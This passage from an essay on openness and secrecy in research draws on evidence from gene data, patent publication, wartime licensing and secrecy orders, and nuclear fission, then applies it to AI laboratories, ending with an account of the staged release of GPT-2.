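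Scientists started publishing more about the first group in 2002 and about the second a year later. The two groups then had similar numbers of publications each year, but scientists never learned as much about the second group's links to diseases and other traits. The results are consistent with an extra year under Celera's control causing a permanent loss of one year of research. Overall, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

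Her estimates take Celera's entry into the race as given, and she did not assess whether it sped up the sequencing. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera's announcement, and many observers credited Celera. If Celera entered because it hoped to sell exclusive data, a rule against exclusivity might have delayed the sequencing of the whole genome.

If each year under Celera's control meant a full year of lost research on a gene, the 1,047 genes that became public in 2002 lost one year each and the other 635 lost two, for a total of 2,317 gene-years. Averaged over all 27,882 known genes, the loss is about one month per gene. By this rough estimate, competition from Celera did more good than harm if it made the average gene available more than a month sooner. The estimate treats all genes as equally valuable, and nobody knows how fast the public project would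 have gone without a rival. But a restriction can hold back follow-on work and still speed up a field if it draws in a fast competitor.

Celera also shows how much a short lead can be worth. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for its data, even though they knew all of it would be free by 2003.

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They found that gene patents on average had no important effect on later scientific research or commercial investment, so the Celera case should not be taken as evidence that exclusive rights over genes generally hold back research. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would have been misleading here too.

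Both findings can be right. A patent makes the gene sequence public for anyone to read and pass on, while Celera restricted how people could use and share its data. Researchers may also have ignored some of the patents. As Williams notes, the patent office repeatedly changed its policy on genes, and courts varied in how they enforced existing patents. The main limitation of the later result is that it is an average, so a few patents could still have done a lot of harm. For AI, the contrast between the patents and Celera's restrictions suggests that the terms on which outsiders can use a model may matter more than whether somebody owns it. A licence that let people study a model's weights but barred them from commercial use would put outside developers in roughly the position of Celera's users.

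### Publishing applications before the patent arrives

The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. It never published applications that it rejected or that the inventor withdrew. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000.

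Supporters in Congress argued that secrecy led American researchers to repeat work that foreign competitors had already done. Opponents thought early publication would harm inventors, and 26 Nobel laureates warned the Senate in a letter that it would stifle new inventions. To satisfy the critics, Congress let applicants opt out if they did not seek patents abroad. It also gave patent holders a right to royalties from anyone who had used the invention between publication and grant. Only about 8% of applicants opted out.

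Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) estimated in *Patent Publication and Innovation* that the law brought publication forward by about 1.5 years. Many inventors apply for a patent on the same invention in both the United States and Europe. Since the 1970s, the European office had published applications after 18 months. These "twin" patents make a good comparison group because they cover the same invention and only the American rule changed. In their working paper, Hegde and colleagues tracked 316,563 such pairs from 1998 to 2003.

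After the law took effect, the number of citations the American patents received within ten years rose by 14.7% relative to their European twins. The first few citations arrived 25% to 29% sooner, measured from the application date. Some of this speed-up is automatic, since nobody can cite an application they cannot see, but the larger number of citations suggests that inventors learned from the earlier publication.

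To look for duplicated work, Hegde and colleagues measured how much each patent overlapped with later ones. Overlap fell by about 2% among the most similar patents and rose by about 12% among those in the middle of the range. This means inventors built more on one another's work but were slightly less likely to invent the same thing. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, presumably because they could find out earlier that someone else had already made the same invention. The evidence on abandonment is weaker than the rest because it comes from a simple before-and-after comparison.

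The law's effect on research spending is especially relevant to Bostrom's question. A company has only one research budget, so Hegde and colleagues could not use twins to measure this effect. Instead, they compared listed American companies in fields with long waits for a patent, where the law made the biggest difference, with companies in faster fields. Speeding up disclosure by an extra 16 months was associated with a 4% increase in research and development spending. By their estimate, this is equivalent to raising the research tax credit by at least 6 percentage points. The increase was largest in industries where technologies are quickly replaced, which describes AI well.

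This comparison is more fragile than the one with twins. Technology shares boomed and then crashed around 2000, and digital communications was among the fields with the longest waits for a patent, so companies in fields with long waits may have changed their spending for reasons unrelated to publication. Hegde and colleagues found that spending in the most and least affected companies had followed similar trends before the law, and they repeated the main citation analysis without software patents. These checks reduce the doubt but can't remove it entirely.

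A different weakness of the citation result is that it measures only what a second, American publication added, because anyone could already read the European version of each application after 18 months. The result therefore depends on American inventors having overlooked the European version, and two findings suggest that they did. When the earlier version was Japanese, and so harder for most inventors outside Japan to read, the law reduced the wait for the first citation by 37%, compared with 20% when it was European. Citations by companies to their own earlier patents, which they already knew about, did not rise consistently. If many inventors did read the European applications, the true effect of publishing an invention for the first time would be larger than the study found.

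### German firms whose patents went to American rivals

Hegde and colleagues studied companies that published sooner but kept their exclusive rights. Companies that lose those rights provide a harder test. During the First World War, the US government confiscated 4,706 German-owned American patents, and licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Any American company could apply for a license, and had to pay a royalty. Bayer had the most patents on the list, with 551, followed by BASF with 308.

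Earlier research by Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors patented about 20% more in the affected fields. *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) examined the effect on German inventors. In theory, this effect could be positive or negative, because compulsory licences reduce what an inventor can expect to earn but also increase competition, which can push a company to invent more.

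*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, a 2015 working paper by Baten, Bianchi and Moser, covers all 79,591 chemical patents that the German patent office issued on applications from 1900 to 1930. It divides them into 212 fields, such as azo dyes or ammonia. The Americans had licensed at least one German patent in 101 of these fields, and the other 111 serve as the comparison group.

After 1918, German inventors filed 28% more patents a year in the affected fields than patenting in other fields would predict. Some of these may have been defensive patents with little new in them, so Baten and colleagues also counted only patents whose owners had paid Germany's high renewal fees for at least five years. By that count, the increase was 17%.

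Baten and colleagues also looked at the 50 firms whose patents the Americans had licensed. These firms filed 91% more patents in the affected fields, relative to other German firms. That figure is probably too precise, because most of the biggest companies later combined in the cartel IG Farben, and they had to divide its patents among the members according to their pre-war shares. Without the years after 1924, the increase was 35%, but this shorter period could miss part of the effect because inventors may have taken longer to respond.

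Baten and colleagues attribute the increase to competition. A company that dominates a field has little reason to replace its own profitable product with a better one, as Arrow also pointed out. When rivals arrive, it has to improve or lose business. American firms now had access to the same technology, and new German firms entered. Firms with no earlier patents in the affected fields filed 39% of the German-owned patents there after 1918. The increase came mainly from fields that a few firms had dominated, with hardly any in the most competitive fields.

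Frontier AI does not fit neatly into either group. A few developers do most of the work, as in the concentrated chemical fields, but they already compete hard to have the best model. If competition is pushing them as far as it can, making them share would reduce their profits without giving them a new reason to invest.

The choice of fields probably made the estimated increase too small rather than too large. American firms mostly wanted patents on dyes and explosives, and German producers of these had too much capacity after the war. In azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German patenting fell. When Baten and colleagues used the fields where the government had confiscated patents to predict where firms took out licences, the estimated effect was larger, at about 38%.

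The main weakness is that the German firms lost exclusive rights in the United States but kept their German patents, which still protected them at home. The study also counts patents, not research spending, so a company that switched from secrecy to patenting would look more inventive than it was.

### Opening old inventions once or all future ones

A government can open up existing inventions once, as the US did with Bell's patents in 1956, or adopt a standing rule that applies to all later inventions. For AI, a court order to release one old model would be a one-time opening, and a law requiring developers to release the weights of every new model would be a standing rule.

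By 1956, Bell had already paid for the research behind its patents. The decree gave other inventors access to the results and reduced Bell's income, but it could not undo the research spending. A standing rule takes effect before the research happens, so a company can respond by not doing the research.

A one-off opening can still reduce investment if companies expect another. In the earlier example of a $100 million project, a publication rule cut the laboratory's share of a $300 million method from 50% to 30%. If the laboratory thinks there is a chance q that the government will open up the method, it expects to earn

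$300 million × (0.5 − 0.2q)

This covers the cost as long as q is below about 83%. A laboratory that sees the last opening as a one-off sets q near zero and goes ahead, but under a standing rule q is 1 and the laboratory drops the project. If publication would cut its share to 10%, the laboratory would drop the project once q passed about 42%, so even a moderate fear of another opening could be enough to stop the work.

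Baten and colleagues say the main limit on their conclusion is that German firms saw the American licences as the result of a war and did not expect them to become normal policy. Firms that expected repeated episodes might invest less. Baten and colleagues therefore argue that compulsory licensing can encourage invention if governments can credibly promise to use it only in emergencies.

Such promises are hard to keep. Baten and colleagues cite a 1977 article by economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott that uses patents as an example. Once an invention exists, a government that cares only about the present does best by letting everyone use it. But if it does this every time, inventors will come to expect it. A government that has opened up one successful AI model faces the same temptation with the next.

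Economists' comparisons between affected and unaffected inventions are good at isolating the effect of openness on follow-on work, but they largely cancel out any change in expectations that affects everybody. Suppose the Bell decree had frightened every large American company into doing less research. Fewer new patents would then have cited Bell's inventions, but fewer would also have cited the matching inventions from other companies. The gap between the two groups could have stayed the same while research fell across the whole economy.

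The 1999 publication law was a standing rule, so inventors who applied after it took effect knew what would happen to their applications. This makes it the best evidence here that a foreseeable rule for openness need not reduce research spending. But the law left inventors' exclusive rights in place. German firms did lose exclusive rights, but they did not expect to lose them again. A requirement to publish AI research could be permanent and also take away inventors' exclusive rights, and none of these cases tests that combination.

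### Patents had already given the secret away

The 1956 decree gave engineers permission to use Bell's patents, which they had long been able to read. German chemical patents were public too. The AI methods that matter most for Bostrom's question are often trade secrets, so outsiders lack the information as well as permission to use it.

A rule that forced an AI developer to publish such a method would therefore give its rivals more than the Bell decree gave Bell's. They might make better use of it than the 17% increase in citations suggests. But the developer would also lose more, because a trade secret generally loses its legal protection as soon as it becomes public, while an inventor whose patent application is published can still stop others from using the invention once the patent is granted. Both effects Bostrom describes would probably be larger for AI than for patents, and the studies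 give no reason to think they would grow in proportion.

Inventors who feared early publication could also avoid the 1999 law by opting out, or by keeping the invention secret and never applying for a patent. The companies that Hegde and colleagues studied had mostly decided to disclose their inventions anyway, so the law only made them do it sooner. A general requirement for AI developers would also cover those with the most to lose from disclosure, unless they could hide a method from the regulator.

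Under the new law, some applicants gave up a secret without getting a patent. About 30% of the applications that Hegde and colleagues examined from after the change did not become patents, and the office would still have published many of them. This risk does not seem to have discouraged inventors overall, since Hegde and colleagues estimated that American patenting rose by about 6%. However, that estimate came from comparing whole patent offices rather than twins.

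A published patent leaves out much of what a competitor needs to know. When DuPont first tried to make indigo, a blue dye, some early batches came out green. American patenting in the affected fields grew most about six years after the first licences, which suggests that companies needed years to learn the technology. This gave German firms time to respond before their new rivals became serious competitors. A developer forced to release model weights would have much less time to respond.

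A rule could leave the developer some of this time by delaying publication, as the 1999 law did. Eighteen months is short compared with the life of a patent but long in AI, where a new model may overtake the best existing one within months. A developer might earn most of a method's value before having to publish it. But by then its rivals might have discovered the method themselves or moved on to a better one, in which case publication would do little to speed up progress.

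## What wartime and government secrecy did to invention

During both world wars, governments and scientists kept research results from people who would otherwise have read them. Economists have measured the effects of two such episodes. In both, many of the people who lost access did less new work or built less on the hidden results. In a third episode, nuclear physicists agreed to withhold their own papers, and the Manhattan Project then built an atomic bomb in secret within a few years. The project could advance quickly despite such losses because they mostly affected people outside the secret work.

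### Scientists who lost their foreign journals

The First World War split scientists between the Allies, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the split cut the Allies off from some of the world's best research. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how much access Allied scientists lost and how that affected their work.

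Judging by the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on new journals, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War and about 500 days in 1917. The British journal *Nature* went from 10 days to 27. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of most international conferences, and they did not formally end it until 1926. So the pressure came first from the war and then from a norm that scientists enforced on one another.

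During the war, scientists' citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 85% of their pre-war share, relative to citations to research from home. This overstates the fall because it also counts the rise in citations to home research, which is how the same calculation can give a fall of 131% for the most important papers. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers at about the usual rate, so they probably hadn't seen the new ones, rather than refusing to cite them out of spite.

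Iaria and colleagues tested whether this hurt scientists' own research by comparing those who had depended on enemy research with those who had not. They defined frontier research as the 1% of papers in each field that were cited most over nearly a century. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research were to work from the enemy camp, mainly Germany, compared with only 6% for American biologists.

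After 1914, American biochemists published about 33% fewer papers a year relative to American biologists. Italian physicists, who had relied unusually heavily on enemy research, published 55% fewer than would be expected in a field that relied only on frontier research from home. Output fell most among the most productive scientists. The best work suffered too. Fields that depended on frontier research from enemy countries produced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents, and their scientists' small chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell to roughly zero.

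Losing access to the top 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. If the same is true of AI, keeping a few leading results secret could harm outsiders more than keeping a large amount of ordinary work secret.

The war could have hurt these scientists in other ways, for example by drafting their students or diverting chemists to work on poison gas. But the results held up when Iaria and colleagues compared fields within the same camp and year, allowed for each country's war deaths, and repeated the analysis without chemists. They also found a sharp break in 1914 when they looked only at the United States, where there was no fighting. Before the war, the fields that depended on enemy research had been gaining on the others, so the estimates may be too low.

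However, the study measures only the extra loss of output among scientists who depended on research from enemy countries. Average output fell across the whole sample, and the comparison can't show how much of that fall was due to isolation. It also can't separate the effect of losing journals from the effect of losing conferences and personal contact. A rule that stopped AI laboratories from publishing, but let their researchers meet and change jobs, would be milder than the wartime isolation.

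Isolation may also have helped by increasing variety, which openness had reduced in the programming contests. After 1914, the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, so together the camps may have explored a wider range of problems. But any benefit was too small to make up for the loss among the scientists who had relied on the other side's best research.

Their output had still not recovered by 1930, although the German journals were arriving almost as quickly as before the war by 1927.

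### Inventions that the patent office locked away

On 1 July 1940, the US Congress authorized the patent office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 such orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one patent application in 25. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share exceeded a quarter at the height of the war.

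An inventor under a secrecy order could not disclose the invention or get a patent on it. Breaking the order could mean two years in prison, and there was no appeal. Inventors could offer the invention to the government and ask for payment later. At the end of November 1945, the patent office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. The main exceptions were patents on nuclear energy, and Gross leaves the Manhattan Project's patents out of his analysis.

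The patent office picked out important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing their patents with others would make secrecy look good for follow-on work. Secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. To address this, Gross relied on the secrecy orders ending together, which meant that an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and checked whether the gap in citations changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

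Wartime secrecy reduced later citations to patents, but only for some inventors. Among firms and individuals without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, relative to comparable patents. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret showed no such pattern. Firms' citations to their own patents didn't show it either, as expected, since a secrecy order does not stop a firm from knowing about its own invention.

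Gross found no detectable effect for government research contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with other trusted firms, so some of the people best placed to build on it could still do so. They also had government money and a guaranteed customer, which may have kept their research going despite the secrecy.

The missing citations were mostly those that would have come from inventions filed three or four years later. After that, inventors cited the patents with long and short periods of secrecy at similar rates. This suggests that secrecy cost the field a few years of follow-on work, but that inventors did not forget the ideas for good. (Patents listed no citations before 1947, so the study can't see any follow-on work that earlier patents would have recorded.)

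Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and looked for them in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from one company, and customers may have had other products that did the same job.

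Firms with a high share of secret patent applications were less likely to patent in the same fields after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect was concentrated among small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks it more likely that firms cut their research, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up mainly among large firms.

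In the accounting model, the orders therefore probably reduced both productivity and effort, because other inventors could not build on the hidden work and its owners could not profit from it. This supports the earlier point that a secrecy rule is not simply an openness rule in reverse. But the owners lost profit because the orders often stopped them from selling anything that would reveal the invention. A ban on releasing a model's weights would still let an AI developer sell access to the model, so it should do less harm to the developer's research budget.

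### The physicists who stopped publishing

With the atomic bomb, scientists imposed secrecy on themselves before any law required it. Physicists learned at the start of 1939 that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction could power a reactor or a bomb.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to keep this research from Germany. He and his friends proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who made a discovery first, but ask the editors not to print them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

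The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists and a rival American group promised support. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but agreed to delay his own paper. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They believed American results were already leaking to the press, and they feared losing credit and research funding to anyone who published first. After they published, the Americans did too.

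In April 1939, Joliot's group reported that each nucleus that split released between three and four neutrons. The result persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Openness increased effort in this case because it showed other countries that the subject was worth funding. Schumpeter's argument about lost profits does not account for this effect.

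A second attempt succeeded in the United States a year later. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his position on the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, to set up a committee on uranium papers. He asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. The committee approved harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so physicists would still get credit for them.

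*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around the start of June. The government was barely involved. When Szilard asked its uranium committee for help in April, the committee only suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Within a few weeks of Breit's first letters, his scheme covered all American fission research. By then German troops were overrunning France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now accepted it.

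For an individual physicist, colleagues' requests for secrecy were outside pressure. Fermi had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and he lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result. He kept the result secret only after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him to.

The result mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's group had found that carbon was suitable. German physicists made their own measurements later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. The British also neglected carbon, so the secrecy may have held back Britain as well as Germany.

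The account is plausible, but there is no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the Germans would have trusted an American figure, or whether their government would have paid for a large reactor programme if they had.

### What the silence gave away

When journals suddenly stop printing papers on a subject, readers can infer that the subject has become important. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that nuclear research had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

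Flerov had good reason to look for such papers. According to the Nuclear Museum's timeline of his life, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium can also split without being hit by a neutron. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific director, recalled that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets, as quoted on the bookseller's site JF Ptak Science Books. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits Flerov's story.

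Stalin also had sources other than the silence. Soviet spies had reported on the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, as Högselius and Klüppelberg describe in *Bomb Geographies*. The Wilson Center, which publishes documents from the Soviet project, attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 to both his own scientists and intelligence reports. Flerov's letter may have made a difference, but the project would probably have started without it.

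Soviet physicists also knew a good deal from before the silence. The February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* argued that a chain reaction was possible and cited recent research, most of it published abroad. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* adds that two Soviet theorists calculated in 1939–40 that a chain reaction could occur in slightly enriched uranium with either heavy hydrogen or graphite. When Breit's committee began work, it could hide particular measurements but not the basic idea.

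The same problem could arise with AI. If several laboratories stopped publishing on one training method at the same time, rivals might guess that it worked. They would still have to find out how to use it, but knowing where to look can save a lot of effort. A laboratory that has never published much reveals less when it withholds a result.

### The pace inside a closed project and the pace outside it

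The secret Manhattan Project began in 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Its speed does not show how secrecy affected progress, because the project also had enormous government funding, a wartime deadline and many of the world's best physicists. There was no equally well-funded open project to compare it with.

The accounting model shows how someone who saw only the project could think that progress under secrecy had been excellent, even if research elsewhere had slowed. Suppose that secrecy reduces productivity by 13%, as in the earlier example, while a government increases the project's effort tenfold. With λ = 0.5, the project advances about 2.7 times as fast as before, but with the same effort and no secrecy it would have advanced 3.2 times as fast. If researchers outside the project also lose 13% of their productivity, and half of their effort moves into the project,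 their pace falls by nearly 40%.

The insiders probably lost less than this, because they could still read whatever outsiders published. Szilard used this reasoning in 1939 to argue that Joliot would eventually have to join the agreement, since the Americans would know his results but he would not know theirs. Breit's committee also passed withheld papers to selected researchers, so insiders could still read some of the work kept from everyone else. Secrecy does less harm when the people who can use a result are already in the group that shares it.

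The patents Gross studied are the best evidence for separating contractors from other inventors. Both groups worked under the same law during the same war, but only the non-contractors' patents showed a loss of follow-on work. The comparison is imperfect because contractors also had government funding, and some of their inventions had few uses outside the military.

Secrecy may have protected the government's later investment in the atomic bomb, but it wasn't enough to produce it. When the physicists stopped publishing in 1940, the government's uranium committee was doing almost nothing. Secrecy could still have helped to bring in the money, because a government pays for a weapon partly to have it before its enemies do, and it might have spent less on a design that anyone could read. Celera's entry into the genome race raised a similar possibility.

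Access to information was not the only thing that determined how fast outsiders progressed. According to the Wilson Center, the head of the Soviet atomic project was still pleading for more support in September 1944, even though his government had intelligence from the West. CERN Courier describes how some Manhattan Project scientists argued that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret, and that many countries could build one if they had the right nuclear material. If they were right, publishing the design would have helped most of those countries very little until they could get the material. Computing power could be a similar bottleneck for the largest AI models.

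After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave secrecy about nuclear research a permanent legal basis and created a new category of "restricted data" (Wellerstein, *A tale of openness and secrecy*, Physics Today, 2012). Even so, outsiders could work out some of what the government had left unpublished. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, for example, used their own knowledge to go beyond the official account of the project (Wellerstein, 2012).

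In the short run, a closed project can set the pace of technical advance, because it may have the best technology in the world. Over a longer period, outsiders matter too, since some of them would have made the next discovery. American biochemists were outsiders to German science in 1914, and the papers they never wrote as a result included some of the kind that win Nobel nominations. Today's closed AI laboratories could likewise advance quickly while secrecy slows everyone else, and no one could tell from the laboratories' results which discoveries outsiders had failed to make.

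## How AI researchers' own norms changed what was released

AI researchers have pressed one another both to share more of their work and to withhold some of it. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing a language model and hoped others would do the same. That year the field's leading conference started asking authors for their code, and in 2020 it asked them to discuss the harm their work might do. No law required any of these steps. OpenAI's delay and the request for code affected what people could download, while the request to discuss harm mostly affected what authors wrote. None of the studies of these episodes measured an effect on the pace of AI.

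### Why scientists share at all

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described a norm among scientists that he called communism. Under this norm, a discovery belongs to the whole scientific community, and the discoverer's reward is recognition for having made it first. A scientist who keeps a result secret cannot claim that reward. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an online essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), cites a survey of nearly 2,000 geneticists. In the survey, 91% agreed that researchers should share all their relevant data, though they may have shared less in practice than their answers suggest.

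Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, describes how the norm of sharing research works in AI. Researchers publish mainly at a few large conferences, and colleagues also expect them to post their software. Anyone can use the ideas in a published paper, and its authors can ask only for a citation. In return for sharing their work, researchers get status and better jobs.

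The desire for recognition explains why scientists publish finished work, but not why they would publish an intermediate result that helps their rivals. The philosopher Remco Heesen addressed this in a 2017 model in which scientists race through a project with several steps. Whoever finishes a step can either publish it for credit or hide it to get a head start on the next one.

Suppose two equally fast groups are working on a two-step project. Each step takes a year on average, and one group has just finished step one. If it publishes the result, it gets the credit for that step and has a 50% chance of finishing step two first. If it hides the result, it has a 50% chance of finishing step two before its rival finishes step one, in which case it gets the credit for both. Otherwise the rival publishes step one and gets the credit for it, and each group then has a 50% chance of finishing step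 two first.

| Credit for step one | Credit for step two | Expected credit if it publishes | Expected credit if it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 80 |

Heesen proved that scientists will always publish if later steps never earn more credit, relative to their difficulty, than earlier ones. According to the essay, this condition probably doesn't hold for artificial general intelligence, where the last step could be worth far more than the rest. In the essay's example, scientists benefit from hiding their work once the second step is worth more than twice the first.

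When Heesen's condition holds, scientists would share anyway, so the norm isn't really outside pressure. The norm makes more difference in a second 2017 model, by the philosopher Michael Strevens. Suppose two equally fast groups each have a 50% chance of eventually making a discovery. Each then has a 37.5% chance of making it first, and there is a 25% chance that neither makes it. If sharing raises each group's 50% chance to 60%, its chance of being first rises to 42%, and the chance that neither succeeds falls to 16%.

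Both groups therefore gain from an agreement to share, but either could gain more by reading the other's results and hiding its own. So the agreement needs enforcement, such as disapproval from colleagues. It also has to speed up everyone about equally. A group that believes it is ahead may expect sharing to help its rivals more than itself, and according to the essay, successful AI developers probably do usually believe they are ahead.

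In 2018, more than 3,000 AI researchers signed a public statement that they would not write for, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a planned Springer Nature journal that would charge readers. They argued that machine learning already had good free outlets and did not need a closed one.

The journal started in January 2019 despite the boycott. Most AI papers were already free to read, so the boycott defended existing openness. It may have stopped paid journals from becoming more common, but it is unlikely to have sped up research.

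### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text and can then write passages of its own. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI published a paper on how it had built the model but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It also withheld the training data and some of the code.

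*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI decided to release the larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time. OpenAI feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media, and it wanted to watch how people used each version before releasing the next.

The staff Shevlane interviewed also expected much more powerful models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to caution before it really mattered. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar design, and OpenAI wanted to draw attention to the risks before somebody else released such a model in the normal way.

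OpenAI made this decision itself, against the norm of its field. But the delay could work only if every other group able to build a similar model also waited, so OpenAI's example put outside pressure on those groups to share less.

Many researchers objected to OpenAI withholding the full GPT-2 model. Some thought the model was too small an advance to justify this, since OpenAI had mostly enlarged an existing kind of model. Others expected someone to reproduce it within a month or two. Some also suspected that OpenAI was calling its work dangerous to advertise it, and journalists getting to try the model before most researchers added to that suspicion.

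Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, objected that researchers needed the largest model to find defences against it. OpenAI did share the larger versions with four outside research groups. The groups had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and they could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds.

### Who copied the model and who waited

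| 2019 | Released by OpenAI | Released by others |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-2 with 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Smaller versions of Grover, a similar model that writes news articles |
| August | 774 million | A copy of the largest GPT-2, by two students |
| September | | The largest Grover, and CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

Zellers's team built Grover in about two months. It published the training code and the smaller versions in May, but gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. Shevlane got the impression that Zellers would have been happy to release the largest version to everyone, because the team had also built a program that could detect Grover's articles. Zellers waited because some colleagues thought such models were dangerous and he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". This is quite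 good evidence that a norm affected the release, since Zellers delayed it without sharing OpenAI's view of the risk.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark of OpenAI explained the risks but did not fully persuade him. Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. The researcher thought the model would do little harm, but that respecting OpenAI's delay would help establish a habit of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy agreed and kept his model private. It turned out to be much weaker than the original, so his decision made little practical difference.

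In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the largest GPT-2 model, partly to show how easy it was to make. They used about $500,000 worth of computing, mostly on experiments that turned out to be unnecessary. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for less than $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to control.

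All these projects ran on Google's computers, and the students paid nothing. According to Gokaslan, Google wanted to show that its chips were good for training large models, so that other people would pay to use them. Computing power is a complementary asset to models like GPT-2, so Google, which sold it, profited when such models became easier to build, regardless of what OpenAI wanted.

Several companies did wait. Hugging Face, which otherwise strongly favoured open research, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI's schedule, although it said people were overestimating the risk of fake news. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights.

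It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from the norm. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that the company had borrowed a lot from GPT-2 and thought it would be unfair to release a large model first. The company also expected OpenAI to release its own soon. An OpenAI employee said NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, but another pointed out that a company selling chips has less reason to give away weights than code. AI21 Labs is the clearest case of the norm's influence, because it waited even though it disagreed with OpenAI.

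Shevlane argues that companies are better placed than universities to enforce such restraint. They can order their researchers not to publish, and they employ lawyers and public relations staff who worry about scandals. Universities have little such control, and there are many of them. Almost 500 organisations had papers at one leading AI conference in 2020. A few people who refused to join were enough to end the delay, as happened when physicists first tried to keep fission research secret in 1939.

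### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane estimates that someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a model similar to the largest GPT-2 about four to seven months after the announcement. OpenAI waited about nine months to release its own, so for the last part of that delay it was holding back something that people could already get elsewhere.

In November, Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI had found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but almost no sign that they were doing it. Misuse might have been just as rare if OpenAI had released everything in February, so this doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI also couldn't see much of what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing.

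Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could not work once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a small version, because a determined group could build the larger versions itself. They recommended that laboratories tell one another more about unpublished work. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know how close others were to a similar model, and it could find out little about how attempts to copy GPT-2 were going. A senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release.

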